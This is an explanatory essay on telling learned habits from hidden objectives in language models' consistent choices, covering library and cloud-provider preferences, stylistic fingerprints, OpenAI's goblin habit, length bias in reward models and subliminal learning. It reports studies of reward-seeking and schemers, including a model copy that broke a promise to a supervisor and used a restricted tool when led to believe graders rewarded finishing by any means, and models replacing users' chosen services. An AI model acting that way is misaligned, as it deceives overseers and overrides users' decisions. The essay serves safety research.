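# Telling habits from hidden objectives in AI models' consistent choices

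## What is an open choice, and what could explain a model that always makes it the same way?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Companies now sell these models as coding agents. A person describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent writes a program, runs it and fixes it until it works. The description never settles every detail. It seldom names the libraries (packages of ready-made code) to use, and it hardly ever specifies variable names or the order of steps, so the agent makes these choices itself. Models make many of them very consistently. This interests researchers in AI safety, who study how AI systems come to act against the intentions of their makers or users, because the consistency could be a pattern left by training or a sign that the model is working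 towards something nobody asked for.

### Two libraries that both work

Suppose a shop owner gives a coding agent a file of sales records and asks for total sales per region. Libraries A and B can both read the file, group the rows and add up the figures, and a program built on either one passes all the automatic tests of the totals. The agent uses A. The next day a hospital asks for average waiting times, and the agent uses A again, as it does in every one of five hundred such jobs.

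Real LLMs make choices like the one in this example. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs used pandas, the established table library, in 58% of tasks and Polars, its newer counterpart, in none.

The *specified goal* is what the user or developer has asked the model to achieve, which here is correct totals per region. If programs that meet this goal can differ in some feature, such as the library they import, the agent's decision about that feature is an *open choice*. A *consistent choice* is an open choice that a model keeps making the same way. The term is meant to imply nothing about the reason.

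*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to the choice between trained models. It calls a problem underspecified if many distinct solutions solve it equally well. Models from the same training procedure, with roughly equal error on fresh test data, behaved differently under altered conditions, even when they differed only in the random starting point of training. So the task leaves the choice between A and B open, and models that pick A for different reasons can score equally well in training.

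Let u be 1 for a program that passes all the tests and 0 for any other. Let v be some further ranking of programs, such as by how common their library is, by their length, or by the money they bring to the maker of A. An agent that picks the program with the highest v from those with u = 1 gets a perfect test score whatever v is. The tests therefore provide no information about v, and more tests of the same kind won't either. The ranking v affects the score only where it overrides u, for example if the agent used A for a file that only B could open.

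All this assumes that A and B work equally well for the model, not just for a skilled programmer. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that AI-written code succeeded far more often with a few dominant frameworks (larger bundles of code that shape a whole application) than with niche ones, where many tasks took more than five attempts or never worked. If the agent tends to botch programs that use B, picking A is a sensible way to meet the specified goal, and the choice needs no other explanation.

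### Four explanations for the same five hundred programs

If the options really are equally good, one explanation for a consistent choice is **frequency** in the training data. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of existing text and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. If nine in ten table programs in that text import library A, the model will give A a probability of about nine in ten at the corresponding point. A setting called temperature can turn this preference into a nearly constant choice. When the model writes, software draws each piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities, and temperature (T) sharpens or flattens them by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and A turns up about 99% of the time. Twist and colleagues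 found less variety of libraries in models with lower default temperatures, though with eight models this is only suggestive.

A second possibility is **past reward**. After pretraining, developers usually finetune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, a *grader* scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a set of tests, another model or a person. The procedure reinforces everything in a high-scoring attempt, including parts that did not help earn the score. If the training machines had A installed but not B, programs that used B would have crashed, and the model would have learned to choose A more often for a reason that has nothing to do with the shop owner's computer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes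 a similar accident. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, a reward meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" persona gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and these mentions then spread to answers written without the persona.

The model may also pick A because of a **grader belief**, meaning that it has come to represent graders as preferring A. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *reward-seeking* for behaviour determined by such beliefs. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model decides in its reasoning to follow the grader's preference and answers 4. Past reward and grader belief are easy to confuse, but they predict different responses to new information about graders.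 Such information would not change a choice that past reward alone had made probable, whereas a reward-seeking model that came to believe that graders prefer B would switch to B, even if no one had ever rewarded it for B.

The last possible explanation is a **wanted result** outside the program. Suppose the maker of A also sells a hosting service that works only with A, and the model picks A so that more customers come to depend on that vendor. "Wanted" is shorthand here. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, defines an "X-seeker" as a pattern within the model that votes for actions it believes will lead to X. The definition is used to predict the model's outputs and doesn't imply that any part of the network is structured like a desire.

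A choice's benefit to a vendor is poor evidence for this last explanation, because a model from another company may favor the same vendor. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) began the study reported in *The Invisible Hand* after one of them asked Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash to debug a program built on an open-source speech library, and the model replaced the library with Google's paid service. But DeepSeek-V2.5, from a different company, also used Google's services in 98.60% of the speech-recognition programs it wrote from scratch. The paper leaves open whether anyone introduced such preferences on purpose, and even if a developer did, that would not show that the model itself is pursuing a goal.

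Some of the four explanations can be true together, because frequency and past reward explain where a choice came from, whereas grader belief and a wanted result concern what the choice depends on now. Months of reward for A could leave a model with a bare tendency to write A, or with a belief that graders like A and a disposition to give them what they like, and its scores during training would be the same either way. The behavioral selection essay generalises the point with a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model. Full reward could go to a model that pursues reward, to a "schemer", which collects reward because that will win it influence for some long-term end, or to a "kludge", a patchwork of narrow tendencies that each suit one kind of training task. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that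 the best-adapted versions of all three behave the same way in training. A complete record of what the grader rewarded would therefore not show which kind of model training had produced.

### Habit, objective and inductive bias

A *habit* is a consistent choice that comes from a learned pattern and is not made to bring about any result. Frequency and past reward alone produce habits. An *objective* is a result that governs the model's choices, so that when a different option leads to that result, the model switches to that option. A high score is the objective of a reward-seeker, and dependence on the vendor is the objective in the wanted-result story. An objective is *hidden* if nobody specified it and the model's ordinary output does not reveal it. The second condition is easily met in the library case, because a program that imports A reads the same whatever led to the import. *Goal-directedness*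 is the degree to which behaviour can be predicted by supposing that it aims at a given result, and researchers have formal measures of it.

This definition of an objective follows *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water will not adjust if the pipe is wider. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in only because a designer optimised it to. However, it defines optimisers by their internal workings rather than their behaviour: a system optimises only if it internally searches through options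 and scores them against an explicit objective.

Kenton and colleagues point out a complication for the library. If training had rewarded B, the agent would now pick B, so the training process and the model together do adapt. That is true of every habit that reward instills, so we have to ask whether the finished model would choose B on learning that B now leads to the result.

Psychologists test whether an action is a habit by making its reward undesirable. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then poisons the food. The pressing is a habit if the rat continues and goal-directed if it stops. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, show how easily this test goes wrong with people. In earlier studies, participants who kept working for a food they had supposedly eaten their fill of often still wanted it, so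 what looked like a habit was goal-directed. According to the review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, goal-directed actions can turn into habits with repetition. A language model's habit, however, may never have had a goal behind it.

People often dismiss a quirk like the agent's as "just a bias", or sometimes "just an inductive bias". Strictly, *inductive bias* is a property of a learning method, not of a finished model. Gordon and Desjardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Suppose the training examples contain only small tables. The rules "import A for every table" and "import A for small tables and B for large ones" both fit them perfectly, and whatever inclines the method towards one of these rules is its inductive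 bias. This isn't a defect, because without some such bias one could draw no conclusion from data, as the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, explains in its entry on the term. More loosely, the term refers to the tendency itself, as it appears in the finished model. Even D'Amour and colleagues write of the inductive biases that a trained model encodes.

Inductive bias in the strict sense can favour an objective as readily as a habit, but confusing the two senses of "bias" makes "just a bias" seem to mean that no objective is present. The behavioral selection essay suggests that a preference for simple solutions might favour a single general drive, such as reward-seeking, over a thousand separate rules, while a preference for fast computation might favour the rules. The phrase at best names part of the cause, and doesn't establish whether that cause produced a habit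 or an objective.

### How this differs from specification gaming

The library case differs from the better-known problem of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the letter of its task but defeats the purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down instead. This met the stated criterion but was not what the designers wanted, whereas a correct sales program that uses A meets the stated criterion and is also an outcome the designers wanted.

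Krakovna and colleagues trace gaming to a badly specified task, and one can repair the specification, for instance by also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face. The shop owner's request has no such flaw, because either library would do. Gaming can also be visible in a single case. One flipped block shows that something went wrong, whereas one program that imports A looks unremarkable, and only a long run of such programs gives reason to look for an explanation. Whether a choice is open depends on what the user has already decided. Gemini's swap of the speech library was not an open choice, since the user had already chosen the library in their own code.

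### Aim and harm are separate questions

Whether a consistent choice serves an objective depends on what would change it, and whether it is harmful depends on how it affects people. Neither property can be inferred from the other, because choices that serve an objective are sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless, and so are choices that don't.

The goblins are a mostly harmless habit; OpenAI grants that a single one could even be charming.

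A habit can also do damage. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and checked which library versions they asked for. Depending on the model, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks in which it named versions included at least one version with a publicly catalogued security flaw. All ten models converged on the same small set of risky releases, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a bias in the training signal. The study did not test for objectives, but old code in the training data would produce this pattern even if the models had no hidden objective.

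A model with a harmless objective might write its loops in one of two equivalent styles because it believes the grader likes that style. The user gets working code either way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used simple, neutral features of Python style for its first measurements of reward-seeking.

The same disposition becomes harmful when the model believes the grader rewards worse behavior. Højmark and colleagues tested copies of an OpenAI model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the job without it. Whether the copy from late in training kept its promise depended heavily on whether the researchers had led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the job by any means. This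 belief made little difference to the copy from early in training.

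## Which choices do models make consistently when the task does not decide?

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 language models for any word, and they answered "serendipity" 41% of the time. Thousands of other English words would have done as well, and nobody benefits from the models choosing this one.

When a task leaves a choice open, many models make the same choice in some cases. In others, one model consistently chooses differently from other models given the same request. Researchers have measured both patterns in code, the use of commercial services, prose, and a game where the player picks the goal.

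### Libraries and programming languages

Much of the evidence on code comes from Twist and colleagues, who tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. One experiment used 525 Python programming exercises from BigCodeBench, a public collection with reference solutions, after excluding every exercise whose description mentioned a library used in its solution. Each model answered each exercise three times, and no model used more than 39 different libraries across all the exercises. All eight used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for arithmetic on arrays, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts.

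Some of this NumPy use is sensible, since many of the exercises involve calculation or charts. But 305 of the reference solutions don't use NumPy, and the models imported it for 192 of those exercises. Twist and colleagues' headline figure uses a different denominator: of the exercises for which a model used NumPy, "up to 45%" had a reference solution without it. Both figures count exercises that can be solved without NumPy, though using it was not necessarily a mistake. The prompt also told the models to use some external library, which encourages unnecessary imports. When the researchers made that instruction more or less strict, the models' preferences stayed much the same.

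In a second experiment, eight models wrote the initial code for five kinds of project, a hundred times per model. For a web scraper (a program that collects data from web pages), all eight used the libraries Beautiful Soup and Requests every time. For a deep learning project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, Llama 3.2 always used TensorFlow, and Mistral-7B always used Keras. These three models received the same request, so the request alone can't explain their different choices. The agreement on web scrapers is weaker evidence of an open choice, because that task may have a best answer.

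The models' choice of programming language is odder, because it often didn't suit the task. On ordinary exercises, they used Python for 90% to 97% of the problems. Twist and colleagues then described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform, which programmers would normally write in a faster language like C++ or Rust. Python was still the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model ever used Rust. Six of the eight models wrote the trading platform in Python at least 96 times out of 100.

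These choices are not strictly open, since the need for speed counts against Python. That makes them useful, because when a preference persists against a stated requirement, someone can measure how much it harms the result. The harm may be small here, because a first sketch in Python is defensible even if the finished platform would need something faster.

To check whether the models knew of more suitable languages, Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for the same projects. The model's first recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. Models wrote Python even when they ranked it low or left it off the list.

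For libraries, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, to compare the ranking by recommendation with the ranking by use. Tau was statistically significant in 9 of 40 combinations, with values between 0.41 and 0.73. That low count probably exaggerates the disagreement, because nearly every program in the database project used the same library, SQLAlchemy, which left hardly any order of use to compare with the recommendations, a problem that doesn't affect the language result.

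A mismatch between what a model recommends and what it does could reflect concealment, but it could equally come from two separate patterns, one learned from articles that compare programming languages and the other from code. Twist and colleagues conclude only that a model's advice is a weak guide to the code it will write.

All eight models are now several generations old. Twist and colleagues expected their successors to behave much the same unless training practices changed, but they also mention early evidence that coding agents working in real repositories (the stored files of existing software projects) use a wider range of libraries. That would make sense even if the underlying preferences had not changed, because many of the choices that are open in a new project have already been made in an existing one.

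### Commercial services

Most of these libraries are free, so it matters little to anyone's income which of them a model imports. Things are different when a program has to call a commercial service, for instance to turn speech into text or to store files. Zhang and colleagues wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 such scenarios and gave them to seven models. To measure how unevenly a model spread its choices, they used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ are the numbers of programs that use each of n providers, the index is

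G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ).

It is 0 when all providers appear equally often and approaches 1 when only one of many providers is used. The median was 0.80, the value for ten providers if one appears in 90% of the programs and the other nine share the rest equally.

Popularity explains only part of this. According to a market report that Zhang and colleagues cite, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%. In the programs that the seven models wrote for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30% and Azure's was 2%.

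The same study looked at user code that already relied on a particular service. In 11,582 responses, about 2% of the total, a model replaced that service with one from another provider, as Gemini did with a speech library. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this most often, at 3.9%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 did so least often, at 1.4%.

The details suggest that models replace named services out of habit when they restructure code, even though replacing a service looks much more purposeful than picking a default. Replacements were most common when the model had to debug a program or translate it into another programming language, jobs in which it often restructures the code. They fell to 0.3% when it only had to add tests or a new function. The services that the models swapped in also did not significantly match the ones they favoured when writing from scratch. A model trying to promote its favourite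 provider should have shown such a match.

Zhang and colleagues then tried different instructions on a smaller set of prompts, chosen to include many that triggered replacements. Telling the model to keep the named service cut the replacement rate by 19.9 percentage points on average. In Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 25.3% to 3.3%. But asking for a fair and objective answer made replacements more common in all seven models.

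None of this shows whether models favour the companies that built them. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models. It compared ten models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and Amazon's Nova, whose developers had a stake in one of the competing services, with three models whose developers had none. OpenAI's models counted as affiliated with Microsoft because the two firms are partners. For each of 20 scenarios, the researchers took the share of a model's programs that used its affiliated provider and subtracted the corresponding share for the three unaffiliated models. If all the models pick Google's service because it is popular, the subtraction removes that effect.

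Six of the ten affiliated models chose their own side's services significantly more often than the controls did. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest excess over the controls, at 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and built whole repositories of ten files, its excess rose to 39.2 points, and all seven affiliated models tested this way showed an excess. Showing the models a list of documented alternatives helped some and made others worse.

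Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's share of the later files was 90.3%, even though those files did unrelated jobs, such as translating text or checking it for unsafe content. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus began with an Alibaba service only 4.5% of the time, but in those runs Alibaba's share of the later files was 77.8%. A model trying to win customers for Alibaba would presumably start with its services more often. It seems more likely that the model continues with whatever is already in the repository, as a human programmer might do to avoid managing accounts with several vendors. Testing this would require checking whether a rival's service persists equally well when chosen first, but the study's measure of persistence counts only runs that began with the affiliated provider.

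### Why a beneficiary does not prove an aim

An observation is evidence of an aim rather than a habit only if it is more likely when the model has the aim than when it doesn't. Some company gains whenever a program uses a paid service, whatever led to the choice, so the fact that a company gains from the excess is not evidence that the model is working for its maker.

The fact that these choices favor the model's own maker is more informative. The controls of Catal and colleagues rule out the simplest explanation, that all models favor popular services. But a company may well train its models on more of its own manuals and sample programs than its competitors do, and this would produce the same excess in a model with no objective.

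The preferences are also rather inconsistent for a deliberate effort to promote a company. In the scenarios where Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered a service, Zhang and colleagues found that two of the seven models, Google's Gemini but also Meta's Llama, favoured Google over Amazon. In the newer study, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services less often than the controls when it wrote single pieces of code, and 16.3 points more often when it worked as an agent. A hidden aim could fit all this, for example if it only applied in longer jobs, but nothing in the data requires one.

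The harm does not depend on whether the model has a hidden objective. A developer whose free speech-processing library is replaced with a paid service gets the same bill either way. Many developers would miss the swap, since 87% of the participants in a test by Zhang and colleagues did not directly notice it and would have accepted the code. A swapped service can also break an employer's rules, such as a ban on using a competitor's products. If models keep writing programs for Amazon's cloud and hardly ever for Azure, Microsoft could lose customers without anyone having decided that it should. And once several files of a project depend on one provider, switching to another becomes expensive, which benefits the current provider.

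### Style

Prose leaves far more choices open than code does. An essay on climate change, for example, can use either "do not" or "don't". Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six recent models identical prompts on four subjects, including climate and maths anxiety, and collected a thousand texts per subject from each model. The rate of contractions ranged from just over 1,200 per million words in one model (about one in 800 words) to more than 30,000 in another (about one in 33).

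Rudnicka and Juzek argue that each model has something like an *idiolect*, linguists' term for a person's habitual way of using language. They contrast this with style in the strict sense, meaning deliberate choices made for their effect on a reader. This distinction is close to the one between habit and objective. They put models on the habit side because the traits are stable, specific to each model and present at many levels of language. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a writer who always wanted to sound formal would avoid contractions just as reliably as one who had never picked them up.

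Together, such traits can identify a model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained a simple statistical classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It reached 52.4% using only layout, length, punctuation and repetition, and 80.1% using only word choice and short strings of letters, so it did nearly as well without counting headings and bullet points.

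The researchers then tried to remove the fingerprint. When they cut words from the start and end of each answer and removed the formatting, capital letters and punctuation, accuracy fell to 67.0%. When they instead had a language model paraphrase the entire answer, accuracy was 71.9%, and with both treatments together it was 55.9%. Since more than half of the answers could still be traced after both treatments, part of the fingerprint must lie in what a model mentions, not only in how it words it.

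Modarres and colleagues tested whether the signal crosses languages by having the prompts translated into Chinese and Persian and letting the models answer in those languages, rather than by translating finished answers. Clues based on meaning carried over best, as one would expect if each model consistently favours certain ideas as well as certain words. The classifier did much worse on tightly constrained tasks, which fits the idea that the fingerprint consists of open choices, because such tasks leave few of them.

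The classifier can also tell closely related models apart, though less accurately. Given answers from two Llama 3.1 models of different sizes, it picked the right model 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also distinguished models from their "students", smaller models trained to imitate them, with 74.6% accuracy for one Llama model and its student. Evidently, even a model trained to imitate another makes some open choices differently.

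Fingerprints matter here mainly because they show how easily consistent choices arise. Few people would think that a model writes "don't" to achieve something, yet how often it does so distinguishes it from competing models. If models make hundreds of small choices this consistently without a goal behind them, the fact that an agent always imports the same library should not by itself raise much suspicion.

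### When the goal itself is open

In all these experiments, someone else had set the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) left the goal open too in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They used a game in which the player is an alchemist's apprentice. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and guesses which two or four ingredients make it, and in what order. The game immediately shows whether the guess was right. The recipes never change, and knowing some of them helps with others. After a practice round, the player has 144 turns to work on any potions they like, followed by a surprise test on all six and on two new ones.

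The researchers compared 175 people with Centaur, a model finetuned on psychology experiments, and with four general-purpose models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played a text version of the game 50 times. The people explored and gradually mastered various potions, even though they received no extra reward for learning recipes. They also differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either found one working recipe and kept brewing it or did surprisingly badly. The models differed clearly from one another, but each model varied very little from run to run.

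This pattern was hard to change. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as the university students in the original study might, helped only to a limited extent. The conclusions held when the potions were renamed as acrobatic moves or nonsense words, and when the newer GPT-5.4 played the on-screen version that people had used.

A "goal" in this game is only the potion that the player picks on a given turn, which is not yet an objective. A model that brews the same potion a hundred times may be picking it as a means to its real objective, success. That would be a sensible strategy for a player who didn't know about the test at the end. But Molinaro and colleagues added every choice to the next prompt, so late in the game the prompt contained a long record of the model making the same potion, and a model trained to continue text might just continue that record. If the recipe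 suddenly stopped working, a model whose objective was success should soon try something else.

Nobody ran that experiment, because the researchers wanted to compare models' choices with people's. The other studies also addressed different questions. Twist and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, Catal and colleagues included unaffiliated models, and Modarres and colleagues altered the finished text. These methods are good for showing that a choice is regular and that the task did not force it. To find out whether the choice serves a purpose, one would have to change its consequences, or what the model believes they are, and see whether the model still makes it. Catal and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as evidence of intent.

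## How can such a habit arise with no aim behind it?

A model can pick up a consistent choice by chance, from a reward that happened to favour that choice, or from text that another model wrote. None of these requires the model to be aiming for a result.

### Chance

To train a language model, software sets the model's initial weights to random numbers and shuffles the training text into a random order. Both depend on an arbitrary number called the random seed. Nobody picks a seed to shape a model's style, so if two models differ only in their seeds, any difference in how they write is accidental.

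Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, measured how large such accidents are. They trained three models, each with a billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and changed only the seed. The three did about equally well on standard tests of common sense. Each model then continued web pages from their first 50 characters, and the researchers trained classifiers to tell which model wrote each text. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A classifier that only counted tokens was right 44.5% of the time, and a more powerful one, which could also use word order and context, was right 46.1% of the time. The second did little better, so the models must have differed mainly in how often they used particular words.

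The researchers also varied the two sources of randomness separately. When only the initial weights differed, accuracy fell to 38.0% and 39.9%. When only the order of the text differed, counting tokens worked better than that, and about as well as when both differed. Order therefore seems to matter more for word choice, perhaps because the effects of early adjustments build up, or because the last texts in training have a particularly strong influence.

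The table compares these results with those for models that differed in other ways.

| What differed between the models | Guessing | Counting tokens | More powerful classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Initial weights and order of text | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion weights) | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
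| Family (six public models) | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |

Models from different families are by far the easiest to tell apart, most likely because their developers use different data and clean it differently. One model could be recognised by its use of "XXXX", which often replaces a deleted phone number or e-mail address. Chance probably plays only a small part in making commercial models recognisable.

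An accuracy of 46% also means that the classifier was wrong more often than right, so the seed produces slight leanings rather than fixed choices. However, a low temperature can turn those leanings into consistent choices. Suppose the seed leaves one model with a 55% probability of importing library A rather than B, and another with 45%. If the software always takes the more probable option, the first model will always import A and the second will always import B. Their preferences would look consistent and opposite, even though only a shuffle caused the difference.

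Longer training weakens these fingerprints: models that Suzuki and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens became harder to tell apart as training went on. But later stages, such as finetuning, add new randomness. When the researchers finetuned three copies of one model on the same examples in different orders, the better classifier could pick the right copy 40.3% of the time.

No grader ever scored the outputs of any of the trained models, so the differences between the models can't come from pursuing reward.

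### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins had a more specific cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the investigators to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

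The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in answers given with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could select this personality, which added an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of responses but contained 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives 66.7/2.5 ≈ 26.7 for Nerdy answers and 33.3/97.5 ≈ 0.34 for the others. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the others.

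That ratio alone does not show that a reward caused the habit. An instruction to be playful might be enough to make the model mention goblins, and people who want a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The comparison showed that the Nerdy reward favoured the outputs with these creatures in about three quarters of the datasets.

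This still didn't explain the goblins in ordinary answers, since that reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. So OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction, though from a much lower level without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes goblins more probable in one can easily do so in the other.

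Finetuning then made the problem worse, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples, and outputs that mentioned goblins had earned high scores. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5. Further searching turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, along with frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding agent, never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

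The inquiry makes a good case that the Nerdy reward caused the habit. The case would be stronger if OpenAI had trained two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, but the company reports no such experiment. It also did not test whether the model mentioned goblins *in order to* score well. Testing that would require leading the model to believe that graders had come to dislike goblins, then checking whether it stopped mentioning them.

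The spread of goblins to ordinary answers somewhat favours habit. The Nerdy reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, so a model that mentioned goblins to get that reward, and knew when it applied, would have kept them to Nerdy answers. But a model with only a vague belief that graders like goblins might have mentioned them everywhere. The instruction in Codex doesn't help distinguish habit from a hidden objective, because a model could obey it in either case.

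### Why answers get longer

Verbosity is a more widespread habit with a similar origin. Many developers train their models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 comes out as

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

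Any feature that helps to predict people's choices can raise the reward model's score. Complete answers tend to be long, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate. If raters then favor the longer answer, the model can learn to reward length itself.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by having a language model pad answers without adding substance. Four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges chose the padded answer 60.1% of the time on average. The researchers repeated the test with lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and asked three people to judge each pair in a sample. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases. The average correlation between having more of a feature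 and winning the comparison was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the people.

Reward models can exaggerate a slight tendency in their training data. In a sample of that data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. Yet on pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models scored a different answer higher than the human majority did more than half the time. Answers with jargon may have won in the original data because they were better in other ways, and the reward models may have learned to score jargon itself highly.

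The bias towards length isn't universal, and a grader's preference can depend on the kind of task. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four of five reward models were worse at picking the correct solution to school maths problems when it was the wordier one. One of the four scored 84.9% when the concise solution was correct and 71.0% when the verbose one was.

When a reward model does score longer answers higher, the effect on the trained model can be large. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that rewarding chat models only for length reproduced most of the apparent improvement from training on human preferences. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a modified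 method that counteracts the length bias, the average hardly changed (1,178 tokens) and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra thousand tokens were evidently not needed for good answers.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows why even a faint bias can matter so much. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose that an answer's reward is q + cℓ, where q is its quality, ℓ its length and c a small positive number. If all the answers in a group are equally good, q drops out in the subtraction and c drops out in the division, which leaves

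(ℓ − average ℓ) / (standard deviation of ℓ).

The procedure then reinforces long answers just as strongly for a tiny c as for a large one. In practice, answers usually also differ in quality, which weakens the effect. But the options in an open choice are equally good, so the choice is especially sensitive to any small preference of the grader. The same calculation applies if ℓ counts goblins, or is 1 for programs that import library A and 0 for the rest.

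### Habits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI's finetuning data passed on the goblin habit through text that mentioned goblins. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and finetune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never receives the instruction, yet when asked for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" more often than before.

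One proposed explanation is that the teacher and student models start from the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Another is that the probabilities of unrelated tokens are linked inside a model. Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and that a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls.

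The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using the model's default opening instruction. When the same instruction was present during testing, mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Without any opening instruction, they never exceeded about 13%. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small correction to the original weights without changing them. It was weak if the correction was too simple or too complex, and it disappeared when the researchers finetuned all the weights.

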